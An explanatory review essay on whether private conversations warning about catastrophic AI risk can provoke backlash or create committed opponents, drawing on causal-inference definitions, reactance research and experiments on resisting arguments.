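# Backlash and Counter-Mobilization Provoked by One-on-One Advocacy About Catastrophic Risk

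## What would count as creating an opponent

Risk advocacy is the attempt to persuade people that a danger is serious and that they should act on it. Much of it happens in public, through books and campaigns, but much also happens in private conversations with friends, colleagues or relatives. People have had such conversations about nuclear war and climate change for decades. AI safety advocates, who include researchers, campaigners and worried private citizens, now use them to warn that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. Many of these advocates want governments to act. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that one of the biggest barriers to government action was that neither voters nor officials took the risk very seriously.

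A bad conversation might turn someone into an opponent, not just fail to persuade them. Suppose an advocate tells an acquaintance over dinner that a technology may kill everyone. The acquaintance finds this irritating and says so. Two years later, she is writing articles against regulating the technology and giving money to a group that lobbies against regulation. Did the conversation cause her to become an opponent?

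By then she is a committed opponent, meaning someone who repeatedly spends time, money or reputation opposing the advocate's cause. To blame the dinner for that, we would need to know how she went from annoyance to campaigning, and that she would not have become a committed opponent anyway.

### From irritation to organised opposition

Several different things can go wrong after a conversation, and people tend to call all of them "backlash". In rough order of seriousness:

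| Step | What the acquaintance does | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Irritation | Feels annoyed and argues back, aloud or silently | Ratings of anger straight after the conversation |
| Avoidance | Changes the subject, stops replying | Refusals of a second conversation |
| Dislike of the advocate | Decides the advocate is a crank or a bully | Ratings of the advocate's warmth and competence |
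| Boomerang effect | Moves away from the view the advocate urged | Her attitude, against that of similar people who had no conversation |
| Greater attitude certainty | Holds the same view, but more firmly | How sure she says she is |
| Public commitment | Takes a position where others can hold her to it | Signatures, posts, speeches |
| Sustained action | Keeps giving time, money or reputation | Hours, donations, articles over months or years |
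| Counter-mobilization | Organises people and money, with others, against the advocate's movement | Organisations, staff, budgets |

Evidence that people reach one step does not show that they go on to the next. If half the people at each step went on to the next, about one in 64 of those who felt irritated would reach sustained action. The real proportions could be higher or lower, and nobody has measured the whole chain.

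Disliking an advocate is different from moving away from the advocate's view. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021 draft), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that several theories of backlash confuse the two. He says theorists see that people dislike messages that contradict them and conclude that the messages push people the other way. In his experiments, people moved towards the information whether they liked it or not. A typical effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of individual scores from their average), and only a third to a half of it remained ten days later. Those figures describe successful persuasion, and backlash might last longer. Still, an attitude that shifted at dinner would probably need something to sustain it for two years, such as a public stand or a new set of friends.

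The gap between holding a view and acting on it is better documented, mostly by sociologists studying why sympathisers don't take part. *Micromobilization*, a teaching text on how people join movements, reports a study by Klandermans and Oegema of the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles in the 1980s. Of the people they sampled, 74 per cent opposed the missiles and 4 per cent took part in a large demonstration against them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, local residents founded a group to stop the plant from restarting. Only 13 per cent of the residents who agreed with the group's goals took part in its activities, and the most common reason the others gave was that they had not known it existed.

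Even a stated intention to act doesn't reliably predict action. In a later Dutch petition campaign, 18.2 per cent of those who had said they would sign changed their minds within months, and 14.8 per cent of the rest never signed. In a survey of 10,347 people in six European countries, analysed in *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2024), about 20 per cent said they had joined a demonstration in the previous three years, and another 36 per cent had not but might. All these figures concern support for a cause, so applying the same pattern to opposition is an assumption. It seems reasonable, because opponents also have work and family commitments.

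The steps need not come in the order of the table. *Micromobilization* also describes interviews with 34 women who had become involved in a movement. Many named an ideological conversion as their reason, but for most the conversion came after they had met other participants. So the acquaintance's own account ("that dinner was when I realised these people were dangerous") is weak evidence of why she became an opponent. Some people may also become opponents without a boomerang effect. Klandermans, in *How Group Identification Helps to Overcome the Dilemma of Collective Action*, assumes that people are more likely to protest the more they feel that others are unjust to a group they identify with. An engineer who hears that her profession is endangering the world could come to feel that her profession is being treated unjustly without changing her estimate of the danger.

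### The counterfactual definition

The effect of a conversation on a person is the difference between what she does after it and what she would have done without it. Comparing her views before and after does not isolate that effect. Over two years the technology changes, her employer changes, and political parties take sides, and any of these could have changed her views without the conversation.

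Courts ask for the same comparison when someone sues a drug company over a side effect. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) describes the usual test, under which the drug counts as the cause only if the harm would not have happened "but for" the exposure. This test leaves open what would have happened instead. The statisticians Dawid, Musio and Murtas, in *The Probability of Causation* (2017), use the case of a woman with a headache who takes two aspirins. Otherwise she might have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, and the question has no definite answer until someone picks one of these alternatives. Likewise, a clumsy warning at the dinner could do harm compared with a tactful one but none compared with silence. An advocate needs the comparison with silence to decide whether to speak, and the comparison with tact to decide how.

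Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, wrote the definition down formally. Each person *i* has an attitude she would express after information in favour of a policy, Y*ᵢ*(pos), and one she would express after no information, Y*ᵢ*(control). The effect of the favourable information on her is

τ*ᵢ* = Y*ᵢ*(pos) − Y*ᵢ*(control).

If τ*ᵢ* is below zero, information in favour of the policy lowered person *i*'s support for it, which Guess and Coppock call backlash. For information against the policy, backlash is a τ*ᵢ* above zero. Their definition covers only this boomerang effect, not dislike, avoidance or organising.

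Nobody can observe τ*ᵢ*. Either the acquaintance had the conversation or she did not, so one of the two attitudes in the subtraction is always missing. Neither asking her again later nor using a better questionnaire would supply it.

Researchers can compare groups. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives the message, so apart from the message the two groups differ only by luck. The gap between their averages then estimates the average of all the individual effects. If that average is negative, at least some people must have moved against the message, but little follows about any particular person from a positive average. Guess and Coppock therefore also looked at subgroups, especially people who had opposed the message beforehand, since most theories predict backlash there. A clearly negative average within a subgroup would likewise prove that backlash occurs, although no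 result could prove that it never does.

They found no evidence of it in their three survey experiments. However, they concede that people who stay calm while reading "relatively sterile descriptions of academic studies" may react differently when arguing with an opponent, and a heated dinner conversation is much more like arguing than reading.

### Averages and the people inside them

In an invented example, 1,000 people each talk with an advocate, and a researcher scores their concern about the risk on a seven-point scale. After the conversation, 100 people are one point more concerned, 10 are one point less concerned, and 890 are unchanged. The average rises by (100 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.09 points. A report would correctly describe this as a small positive effect, even though ten people moved away from the advocate's view.

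Guess and Coppock considered using the spread of scores to detect backlash, because scores should scatter more widely if some people move up and others down. They regarded the spread as only partly informative, since it also widens when everybody moves the same way by different amounts. In the invented case, it would not reveal the ten. If the standard deviation was 1.70 points without the conversations, and who moves has nothing to do with where they started, it becomes 1.73 with them. It would still have been 1.73 if the ten had stayed put.

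*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) makes the same point about a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points. The drug might save 250 patients in every 1,000 and harm nobody, or it might save 350 and kill 100, and the trial would show the same survival rates either way. The paper adds that "the" effect of a treatment depends on who is in the study. This matters for research on conversations because the people who volunteer for it probably aren't the ones who would walk out of a conversation angry.

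Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that even a perfect experiment cannot in general determine the share of people whom a treatment harms, but that it can put limits on that share. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 become committed opponents after a conversation, and 10 in every 1,000 do so without one. The average effect is zero. The conversations may have changed nothing, or they may have created all ten opponents in the first group while keeping ten other people from becoming opponents. Any number in between also fits the data, but the conversations created no more than ten opponents per 1,000 people, because the first group has only that many. For a rare outcome this is a fairly tight limit, and detailed information about the listeners can tighten it further.

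Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and it is good at estimating the size of an average effect. But studies usually report only averages, so combining more of them would not reveal the ten lost listeners. A small rise in average concern might also do more harm than good overall, if one determined opponent does more damage than ten mildly persuaded people do good.

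### Creating an opponent and revealing one

An advocate creates an opponent only if the other person would not have become a committed opponent without the conversation. Some people were already opponents. They may have distrusted talk of catastrophe for years, and the conversation revealed their opposition because it was the first time anyone had asked. The two cases look alike to the advocate, and there are cases in between, such as a person who would have campaigned anyway but started a year sooner because of the conversation.

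Advocates are badly placed to tell whether they created an opponent or met an existing one, partly because they don't pick their listeners at random. Dawid and colleagues point out that an onlooker who sees a woman take aspirin may infer that her headache is a bad one, and so expect a slower recovery whatever she takes. An advocate may likewise be drawn to a colleague who has just said something dismissive and was already a likelier opponent. A correlation between quarrelling with advocates and later opposing them is therefore weak evidence that the quarrels caused the opposition, since earlier hostility could account for both.

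A fair comparison group makes it possible to do a little better. Dawid and colleagues distinguish between asking what a cause will do (should she take the aspirin?) and asking what caused a known result (did the aspirin cure her?). In their invented trial, 30 per cent of patients recover with aspirin and 12 per cent without. If a patient took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin was responsible is between 60 and 100 per cent, and the trial cannot narrow that range. The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the recovery rate with aspirin divided by the rate without it.

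Suppose 20 in 1,000 people become committed opponents after a conversation, and 10 in 1,000 comparable people do so without one. The risk ratio is 2, and for each of the 20, the probability that the conversation caused their opposition is at least one half. Some courts use the same threshold. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a case about breast implants in which a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk". If the figures were 12 and 10, the minimum probability would fall to one sixth but the maximum would still be 1, so a small difference between the groups does not rule out that the conversation caused a particular person's opposition.

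Finding that the dinner was a cause of the acquaintance's opposition does not rule out other causes. Dawid and colleagues insist on speaking of *a* cause rather than *the* cause, since a man's smoking and the polluted road outside his house may each have been necessary for his cancer. Similarly, the acquaintance might have forgotten the dinner if a lobby group had not offered her a platform, and she might have turned the group down if she had not remembered the dinner.

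### When no opponents turn up

An advocate who has had a hundred of these conversations, and knows of no one who became an opponent, cannot conclude that there is no danger. The same is true of a surgeon after a run of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a formula for such cases by the statistician Hanley, which others call the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is 3/*n*. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of many repeated studies.

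If none of 100 people becomes an opponent after a conversation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no opponents in 100 conversations would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent, which is unlikely but possible. Lowering this limit to 1 per cent would take 300 people without a single case, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000.

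The rule also assumes that somebody checked on all hundred. Avoidance is the second step in the table, and an advocate is unlikely to hear about the later career of a listener who has stopped replying.

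## Reactance theory and its evidence

Psychologists commonly use reactance theory to explain why a listener becomes annoyed, feels contempt for the advocate and moves further from the advocate's position. In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people value choosing for themselves and push back when someone seems to be taking a choice away. He called this motive reactance. People feel it as anger and an urge to argue. Researchers have mostly studied it by showing people bossy messages about health.

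### A freedom, a threat and a response

Brehm's account has four steps. First, a person believes she is free to act in a certain way or hold a certain opinion. According to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), she must know about this freedom and feel able to use it. The acquaintance at the dinner presumably takes it for granted that she can make up her own mind about a technology, and perhaps work on it too.

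Next, something makes the freedom harder to use. In conversation this is usually a freedom threat, the listener's sense that someone is trying to decide for her what to think or do. The speaker does not have to be hostile. Even a favour can threaten a freedom if the recipient feels pressed to return it.

The threat then arouses reactance, and the person tries to restore her freedom. She can do this directly, by doing or believing the opposite of what the speaker urged, which is one way a boomerang effect can occur. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, gives the example of someone who drinks alcohol after seeing a message against drinking. She can also do it indirectly, by criticizing the message's author, denying that heavy drinking is a problem or seeking the company of heavy drinkers. *The Role of Subjective Norm in Persuasion* describes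 a related response, "normative reactance", in which people emphasize what they think others expect of them.

An acquaintance who reacts against an advocate's argument at dinner could call the advocate a crank, or phone a friend who finds talk of extinction absurd. Either response might satisfy her without changing her view of the risk, so a researcher who measured only that view would miss the reactance.

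Few of the experiments involve one person speaking to another. *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* (Bessarabova, 2010) describes one that does, by Wright and colleagues in 1992. Women looked at pictures and profiles of two men and chose one as a possible date. When the experimenter gave no opinion, 56 per cent chose candidate A. When she remarked informally that she liked him and he seemed cute, 86 per cent did. When she told them she saw no choice but to pick him, only 14 per cent did.

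That is a very large reversal, but Bessarabova points out that the study's design makes a reversal easier to find. A woman who wanted to defy the experimenter could do so only by choosing the other man, whereas someone hearing an argument at dinner can shrug, change the subject or agree with half of it.

### What makes reactance stronger

Brehm expected stronger reactance when the threatened freedom matters more to the person and when the threat is more severe. Bessarabova cites work by Rains and Turner in which large requests produced more reactance than small ones, perhaps because they would take more of people's time and money. If this carries over to risk advocacy, urging an engineer to leave her job should provoke more reactance than suggesting she read an article.

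People also resist when they can see that someone intends to persuade them. William Benoit's 1998 meta-analysis of 12 studies found that people were less persuaded by an appeal if they knew it was coming. Field researchers have measured a related persuasion penalty, in which people rate an approach worse if it openly aims to persuade. Rosenberg and colleagues say that people are more likely to feel threatened by someone with power over them or with expert authority, and less likely to feel threatened by someone similar to themselves. If so, a friend starts with an advantage over a professor, although a friend can probably also press harder.

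Some people are more prone to reactance than others. Researchers usually measure this with the Hong scale, a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that younger people showed more reactance than older ones in several studies. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who scored high on proneness. They also report criticism that the scales explain little of people's behaviour and may partly measure bad mood.

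Timing might matter too. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that a person still angry about one threat becomes more sensitive to the next, which they call a reactive spiral. An advocate who returns to the subject twenty minutes after an argument could set one off, but the proposal is recent and has much less evidence than the effect of forceful wording.

### Anger and negative thoughts

For decades researchers did not measure reactance itself, because Brehm thought it impossible. They inferred it from its supposed results, which made it too easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four ways of measuring it, in one experiment about flossing and another about student drinking. The four approaches treated reactance as anger alone, as counter-arguments alone, as both with separate effects on persuasion, or as a single state with anger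 and negative thoughts as its intertwined signs.

The intertwined model fitted the data best for both topics. Reynolds-Tylus reports that many later studies had the same result, as did a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants.

To measure anger, researchers ask people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, from 0 (none of this feeling) to 4 (a great deal). To measure negative thoughts, they ask people to write down what they were thinking as they read. Assistants then split the answers into single thoughts, remove statements of feeling and anything irrelevant to the message, and count the negative thoughts that remain. This is slow, and some thoughts are hard to classify. For example, either a hostile reader or a curious one could write "Is this claim true?"

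Many researchers now use a few ratings instead. A trial with 4,013 participants, *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, asked people whether their thoughts while watching had been mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. It measured freedom threat separately, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." This helps because a message can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom threat, such as bad grammar.

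*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) gives a typical pair of wordings. In April 2021 its researchers showed 190 Americans, none of them fully vaccinated, a post that seemed to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The high-threat version read, "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" The low-threat version read, "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible."

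Felt threat averaged 3.97 on a seven-point scale after the post with "MUST" in capital letters and 3.09 after the other post. The difference is clear, but even the "MUST" post left the average reader at about the midpoint, neither agreeing nor disagreeing that it threatened their freedom. People who felt more threatened reported more reactance, and those with more reactance had less favourable attitudes to the vaccine.

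### How large the effects are

Two meta-analyses from 2025 combine many experiments of this kind. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covered 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. Its results broadly support the idea that forceful language makes people feel their freedom is under threat, which produces reactance, which in turn reduces persuasion. The results varied a great deal between studies, partly with the type of sample and the participants' age and gender.

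*Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news account, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak. The number of threatening features in a message, such as "must" or exclamation marks, did not predict how strongly people reacted. An advocate therefore can't prevent reactance to a warning just by deleting a few words.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), published in *Human Communication Research*, combined 146 results from 33 studies. Compared with milder language, forceful language had a correlation of .21 with anger and .17 with negative thoughts, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of .21 means average anger was about four-tenths of a standard deviation higher after the forceful version.

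The correlation with persuasion was −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts. Squaring these figures shows that anger accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in persuasion and negative thoughts for about 3 per cent. If people were divided into an angrier half and a calmer half, and scores followed the usual bell curve, a correlation of −.23 would put about 43 in every 100 of the angrier people in the more persuaded half, compared with 57 in every 100 of the calmer people.

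Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry. The product of .21 and −.23 is about −.05, or a loss of about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is close to the typical gain in Coppock's persuasion experiments, so forceful wording might cancel much of what a message would otherwise achieve. The estimate assumes that anger causes the lower persuasion. Researchers randomised the wording but not the anger, and people who disliked the advice from the start were probably both angrier and harder to persuade.

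None of this shows that forceful messages produce boomerang effects. Suppose that people who get no message rate their concern about a risk at 4.0 out of 7 on average, and people who get a mild message rate it at 4.5. If people who get a forceful message average 4.2, it has persuaded them less than the mild one would have. If they average 3.8, the message has lowered their concern, which is a boomerang effect. An experiment that compares only the forceful and mild messages can't distinguish these cases because it has no baseline. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* had no group without a message, so its result could reflect either weaker persuasion or a boomerang effect.

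### A boomerang effect that faded within minutes

Bessarabova's dissertation experiment included a group that received no message. It also measured the effect of a forceful message at three points in time, which few reactance studies had done. She divided 439 students at the University of Maryland among 15 conditions, with about 29 in each. Most read a 118-word text on recycling that cited the US Environmental Protection Agency. The high-threat text included the line "You must recycle, there's no other choice!" The low-threat text repeated the command "Recycle!" seven times but never denied that the reader had a choice.

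The students then rated how far apart various ideas were, with 100 standing for a moderate difference. Bessarabova used these ratings to map the ideas. She took a short distance between "recycling" and "me" as a sign that someone intended to recycle, and a short distance between "recycling" and "good" as a sign of a favourable attitude.

Right after reading, students who had seen the low-threat text placed "recycling" 118 units from "me". The distance was 143 without a message and 168 after the high-threat text. The high-threat text therefore had a boomerang effect, weakening the intention to recycle by about as much as the low-threat text strengthened it.

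Other students waited one or two minutes, believing that a slow server was loading the next page. In the analysis that compared the three times, the distances between "recycling" and "me" were:

| | At once | After one minute | After two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful message | 166 | 192 | 139 |
| No message | 141 | 109 | 226 |

The boomerang effect was larger after one minute and gone after two. By then, the students who had read the forceful text had a stronger intention than those who had read nothing, but a weaker one than those who had read the mild text. Bessarabova concluded that reactance may not last.

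The row for students who received no message is a reason for caution. Their distance fell by 32 units and then rose by 117, although they had only waited. Different students were measured each time, in small groups, so much of the movement is probably noise, and the noise is larger than the original boomerang effect of about 25 units. The attitude result is also shaky. One analysis of the immediate answers found a boomerang effect of 15 units, while the analysis across time found almost none (121 against 119). Bessarabova attributes the discrepancy to different ways of aligning the maps.

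*Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure* (Bessarabova, Fink and Turner, 2013) reports a boomerang effect on both attitude and intention among 143 people. It used the same topic and design as the dissertation, but without the delays. The dissertation tested about the same number of students immediately, so the article may describe those same students rather than a replication.

Two further results bear on whether irritation leads to opposition. The forceful text did not turn students against energy conservation, a related cause it never mentioned. If anything, they viewed it slightly more favourably than students who had read nothing. And when Bessarabova asked students about their anger at least ten minutes after the message, the forceful and mild groups no longer differed reliably, but the forceful group was still more irritated with the source of the message (an average rating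 of 34, against 22). At the dinner, too, the acquaintance's dislike of the advocate might outlast her anger about the argument.

### Telling people that they are free to choose

If reactance comes from a threatened freedom, giving the freedom back should reduce it. In an older study that Bessarabova describes, Heilman and Garner asked people to taste vinegar and threatened some of them with a fine if they refused. Compliance was lowest among those who faced the fine and had no say in which vinegar they tasted. When people could pick the vinegar, the fine worked as well as a reward. Reynolds-Tylus reports an experiment in which people felt less threatened by advice to wear either sunscreen or protective clothing than by advice that offered only one.

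An easier method is to close with a statement that the decision belongs to the reader, which researchers call a restoration postscript. Bessarabova added one to half of her messages. The postscript told students that they knew what was best for themselves and ended, "You're free to decide for yourself." The other half ended with filler of the same length.

The postscript helped after the forceful text, reducing the distance between "recycling" and "me" from 168 to 137 and the distance between "recycling" and "good" from 108 to 70. It did harm after the mild text, raising the first distance from 123 to 132 and the second from 81 to 107. Bessarabova suggests that the postscript alerted readers of the mild text to an attempt at influence they had hardly noticed.

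This explanation is plausible, but her own data give it little support. The postscript made no measurable difference to how threatened the students said they felt, although she asked them only after a long distance-judging task. Later results are mixed. Reynolds-Tylus describes a 2017 study by Bessarabova and others, also on recycling, in which a postscript reduced felt threat after a forceful message but had no effect after a mild one. A postscript of fewer than ten words had no effect in radio advertisements about organ donation.

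The listener's temperament may also matter. *Freedom-prompting reactance mitigation strategies function differently across levels of trait reactance*, an experiment with 230 people, compared adding postscripts to a message with warning readers beforehand that it might make them feel pushed. Among people prone to reactance, only the warning reduced the sense of threat.

Rosenberg and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to comply with a spoken request when the speaker adds "but you are free to refuse." Making a spoken request is closer to what an advocate would do at a dinner, but agreeing to a request is easier than accepting that a technology might kill everyone. An advocate would also find it hard to say the phrase convincingly just after telling someone that she has no reasonable alternative.

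### From written messages to a conversation

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes, and the longer ones give little sign of a lasting reversal. Bessarabova describes a 1976 study in which Richard Miller put up 30 posters in student dormitories in favour of cutting foreign aid, then added 170 more. The extra posters made the campaign less persuasive. This loss had shrunk slightly several days after the posters came down, but the change was not statistically reliable. Attitudes never fell below those of students who had seen no posters. Reynolds-Tylus reports another study, in which undergraduates who felt more reactance to a programme about teenage pregnancy still had weaker intentions to practise safer sex two weeks later. This suggests that some effects last, but reactance was not randomised, so the result could also reflect differences that existed before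 anyone watched the programme.

Many participants were students or young adults recruited online. If younger people are more prone to reactance, the experiments may exaggerate how strongly an older official or executive would react. The topics are also narrow. Flossing and drinking mainly concern the person who does them, while risk advocacy asks people to accept a claim about the world and often to support rules for others. Exceptions include Bessarabova's own study, the experiments on climate messages, and *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), in which the images in environmental appeals affected how threatened people felt. Political conservatives in those experiments felt more threatened than liberals did, whichever message they saw.

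Nearly all the messages in the experiments were fixed in advance. Many were written, so readers could not interrupt and writers could not back off when they saw a frown. Conversation could therefore produce less reactance than the experiments suggest, or more if both people become stubborn. Some of the wording is also harsher than most advocates would use. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* criticises an earlier organ donation study for telling people to "Stop the denial!", which a real campaign would be unlikely to do.

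Bessarabova chose recycling, a cause that students already favoured, because earlier researchers had argued that a person who disagrees with a message is already exercising her freedom. In the boomerang effect she found, supporters of recycling became less keen for a minute or so. The acquaintance at the dinner may have been sceptical from the start, and an experiment on supporters can't show whether a forceful warning would make a sceptic more opposed or more certain of her view.

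## Experiments on whether a resisted argument strengthens commitment

A sceptic approached about catastrophic risk will probably argue back, and she may feel that she won. Most research on persuasion records only that the message failed. The psychologists Tormala and Petty object to this in a chapter on resistance to persuasion. A person who has just resisted an argument may hold the same view more firmly than before, and she may be readier to act on it. Either change would bring her closer to being a committed opponent, and a researcher who asked only for her opinion would miss both.

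### Arguments against a person's deepest convictions

Guess and Coppock found no backlash, but they chose the issues, and many people have no strong feelings about one of them, the minimum wage. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, instead asked each participant to name a political issue they cared about deeply and state their position on it. A language model, GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5, then wrote arguments against that position. Participants raised 66 topics, and most had settled views. In one of the five experiments, 76 per cent had held their position for more than four years, and their average certainty was 96 out of 100.

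The first two experiments, both in autumn 2022, used mild arguments of about a sentence each. For example, someone who wanted Congress to deal with healthcare costs might read that some solutions could be unpopular with voters. Participants read four arguments for their own position, four against it, or two of each, and typed a response to each one. Among the 1,782 people in the first experiment, opposing arguments made no measurable difference to how strongly they agreed with their own position. But participants did resist the opposing arguments, as about 25 per cent of responses disparaged the argument when all four opposed the person's position, compared with 9 per cent when all four supported it.

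The second experiment took its baseline a week earlier, so that people would not just repeat an answer they had recently given. It also found no hardening, and opposing arguments made people slightly less certain. People can therefore produce many of the negative thoughts that reactance researchers count without, on average, becoming more entrenched.

For the third experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and asked the model for a "paragraph-long passionate rebuttal" of each participant's position. A comparison group read an unrelated text in the style of a news story. The rebuttals lowered people's agreement with their own position by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not change their certainty. Agreement fell more among people who knew more about politics, whom many theorists expect to be the best at defending their views.

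Most participants in these studies already scored at the top of the seven-point scale, so their answers could show a loss of commitment, but a gain would usually have looked like no change.

### Hostile arguments and the willingness to bear costs

To get round this, Velez and Liu developed two new scales. Their attitude defense scale measures how willing people are to defend their position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech, and their attitude extremity scale measures how willing people are to make sacrifices for it. Only 13 per cent of people reached the top of the defense scale, and fewer than 1 per cent reached the top of the extremity scale. Both scales measure commitment more closely than a rating of agreement does, although they still record what people say they would do.

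Velez and Liu also made the arguments nastier by telling the model to write something emotionally charged that directly attacked what the person had said. A participant who favoured free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts".

The fourth experiment, in October 2023, had 2,017 participants and compared these hostile arguments with an unrelated text. The fifth, later that month, had 1,922 participants and added a group who read a civil rebuttal. The table gives the change each kind of argument produced, in scale points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

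| Experiment and argument | Willingness to defend the position | Willingness to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, hostile | +0.19 (0.07) | +0.18 (0.06) |
| Experiment 5, hostile | −0.02 (0.09) | +0.20 (0.07) |
| Experiment 5, civil | −0.22 (0.09) | +0.09 (0.07) |

In both experiments, hostile arguments made people more willing to make sacrifices, by nearly the same amount. This is decent evidence that an attack can strengthen something like commitment. The result for defending the position is less convincing because it appeared in only one experiment. The average of the two estimates, weighted toward the more precise one, is a rise of about 0.11 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

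The effects are hard to interpret because the scale points have no natural meaning. Velez and Liu compare them with the gap in scores between the least and most politically knowledgeable people. The rise of 0.18 in willingness to bear costs equals 56 per cent of that gap. The whole gap is therefore only about a third of a point, so political knowledge makes little difference to this scale. The rise of 0.19 in willingness to defend the position equals 17 per cent of a much wider gap.

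Velez and Liu conclude that vitriolic arguments were "uniquely polarizing", which slightly overstates their results on willingness to bear costs. The hostile argument raised that willingness by 0.20 and the civil one by 0.09. If the groups were of similar size, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.07. The evidence for a difference is stronger on willingness to defend the position. A civil rebuttal made people less willing to speak up for their view, while a hostile one left them as willing as before. At the least, then, hostility seems to have removed the effect a civil argument would have had.

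Every participant was defending a cause she had said she cared deeply about. Few dinner guests feel that way about AI, though an engineer who has spent ten years building it might. For her, being told that only greed could keep anyone in her job would be the equivalent of the hostile paragraph. The participants also had nobody to reply to. In a live argument the engineer could return the insult, and Velez and Liu suggest that people may match the tone they meet, so that each side becomes more entrenched as the exchange gets nastier. They did not test this or follow up with participants to see whether the extra willingness lasted the week.

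### Noticing that one has resisted

Even a polite argument might make a listener more certain of her view if she notices that she has resisted it. In experiments published in 2002, Tormala and Petty led students to believe that their university might introduce a policy they disliked. The students read a message supporting the policy and argued against it. Some believed the message's arguments were strong, and others believed they were weak. Both groups ended with much the same opinion of the policy, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their opinion than before, while those who thought the arguments were weak did not.

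Tormala and Petty explain this as an inference people draw from their own resistance. If the acquaintance has resisted the best argument for worrying about AI, she can conclude that her view is probably right, whereas resisting a poor argument doesn't tell her how she would have done against a better one. In the same experiments, students who had resisted a supposedly strong message also resisted a later attack better, and their attitudes predicted their intentions more closely.

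*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023) reports two experiments on the same idea. In the first, 241 students who favoured drug tests for people on welfare read three arguments against them. Half expected the strongest arguments against testing and half expected the weakest, but all read the same three. The students typed their thoughts and then received sham computer feedback. Everyone scored 9 out of 10, but some were told that they had refuted the message very well and others that they had given good support to their own position.

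Among students who believed they had refuted the message, average certainty was 7.0 out of 9 if they thought the arguments were strong and 6.1 if they thought them weak. Among students who believed they had only supported their own side, perceived strength made little difference (6.5 and 6.7). It seems to matter whether people think they defeated an argument or just restated their existing view.

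In the second experiment, 287 students received a proposal for compulsory work at their university, which they could avoid only by paying higher fees. Certainty was again higher among students who thought they had refuted strong arguments (6.9) than among those who thought they had refuted weak ones (6.4). Blankenship and colleagues describe this gap as about half a standard deviation, but it is about a third when calculated from the averages and spreads they report. They also asked how willing the students were to discuss their view in public, to discuss it with an opponent and to sign a petition. On a nine-point scale, willingness averaged 6.6 in the first group and 5.8 in the second.

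These two experiments provide the most direct laboratory evidence linking winning an argument to being prepared to take a public stand, but neither had a group that read no message. People who refuted supposedly strong arguments were somewhat more certain than students who had only supported their own side, while those who refuted supposedly weak ones were somewhat less certain. Part of the gap may therefore come from weak arguments lowering certainty, which would help a clumsy advocate. The computer also congratulated every participant, whereas a listener at a dinner gets that kind of feedback only if the other guests approve of her replies.

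Resisting an argument can also leave people less sure of their views. Tormala and Petty ran a further experiment in which students argued against compulsory comprehensive exams and then received fake feedback that their counter-arguments were strong or weak. Their attitudes to the exams did not change. Those told that their counter-arguments were weak became less certain, while those told that they were strong stayed about as certain as before. An advocate who seems to have failed to persuade someone may therefore still have made that person less certain.

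The students then said how many phone calls they would make to tell others about the benefits of the exams. The correlation between attitude and willingness to call was .42 among those who thought their counter-arguments strong, and .16 among those who thought them weak. Tormala and Petty take this as a sign that doubt weakens the link between attitude and action. But the significance level they report for the lower figure implies a group of fewer than 30 people, and in groups that small the gap could easily be due to chance. Also, a student who disliked the exams could act on her attitude only by declining to make calls, not by campaigning against the exams.

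In later experiments by the same researchers, resisting an argument raised certainty mainly in people who had thought hard about it, and only when the argument came from a source with high expertise. A dinner guest who brushes off the subject of catastrophic risk is therefore probably unlikely to become more certain, while the effect is more likely in a machine-learning researcher who argues for an hour with a well-known professor and feels she held her own.

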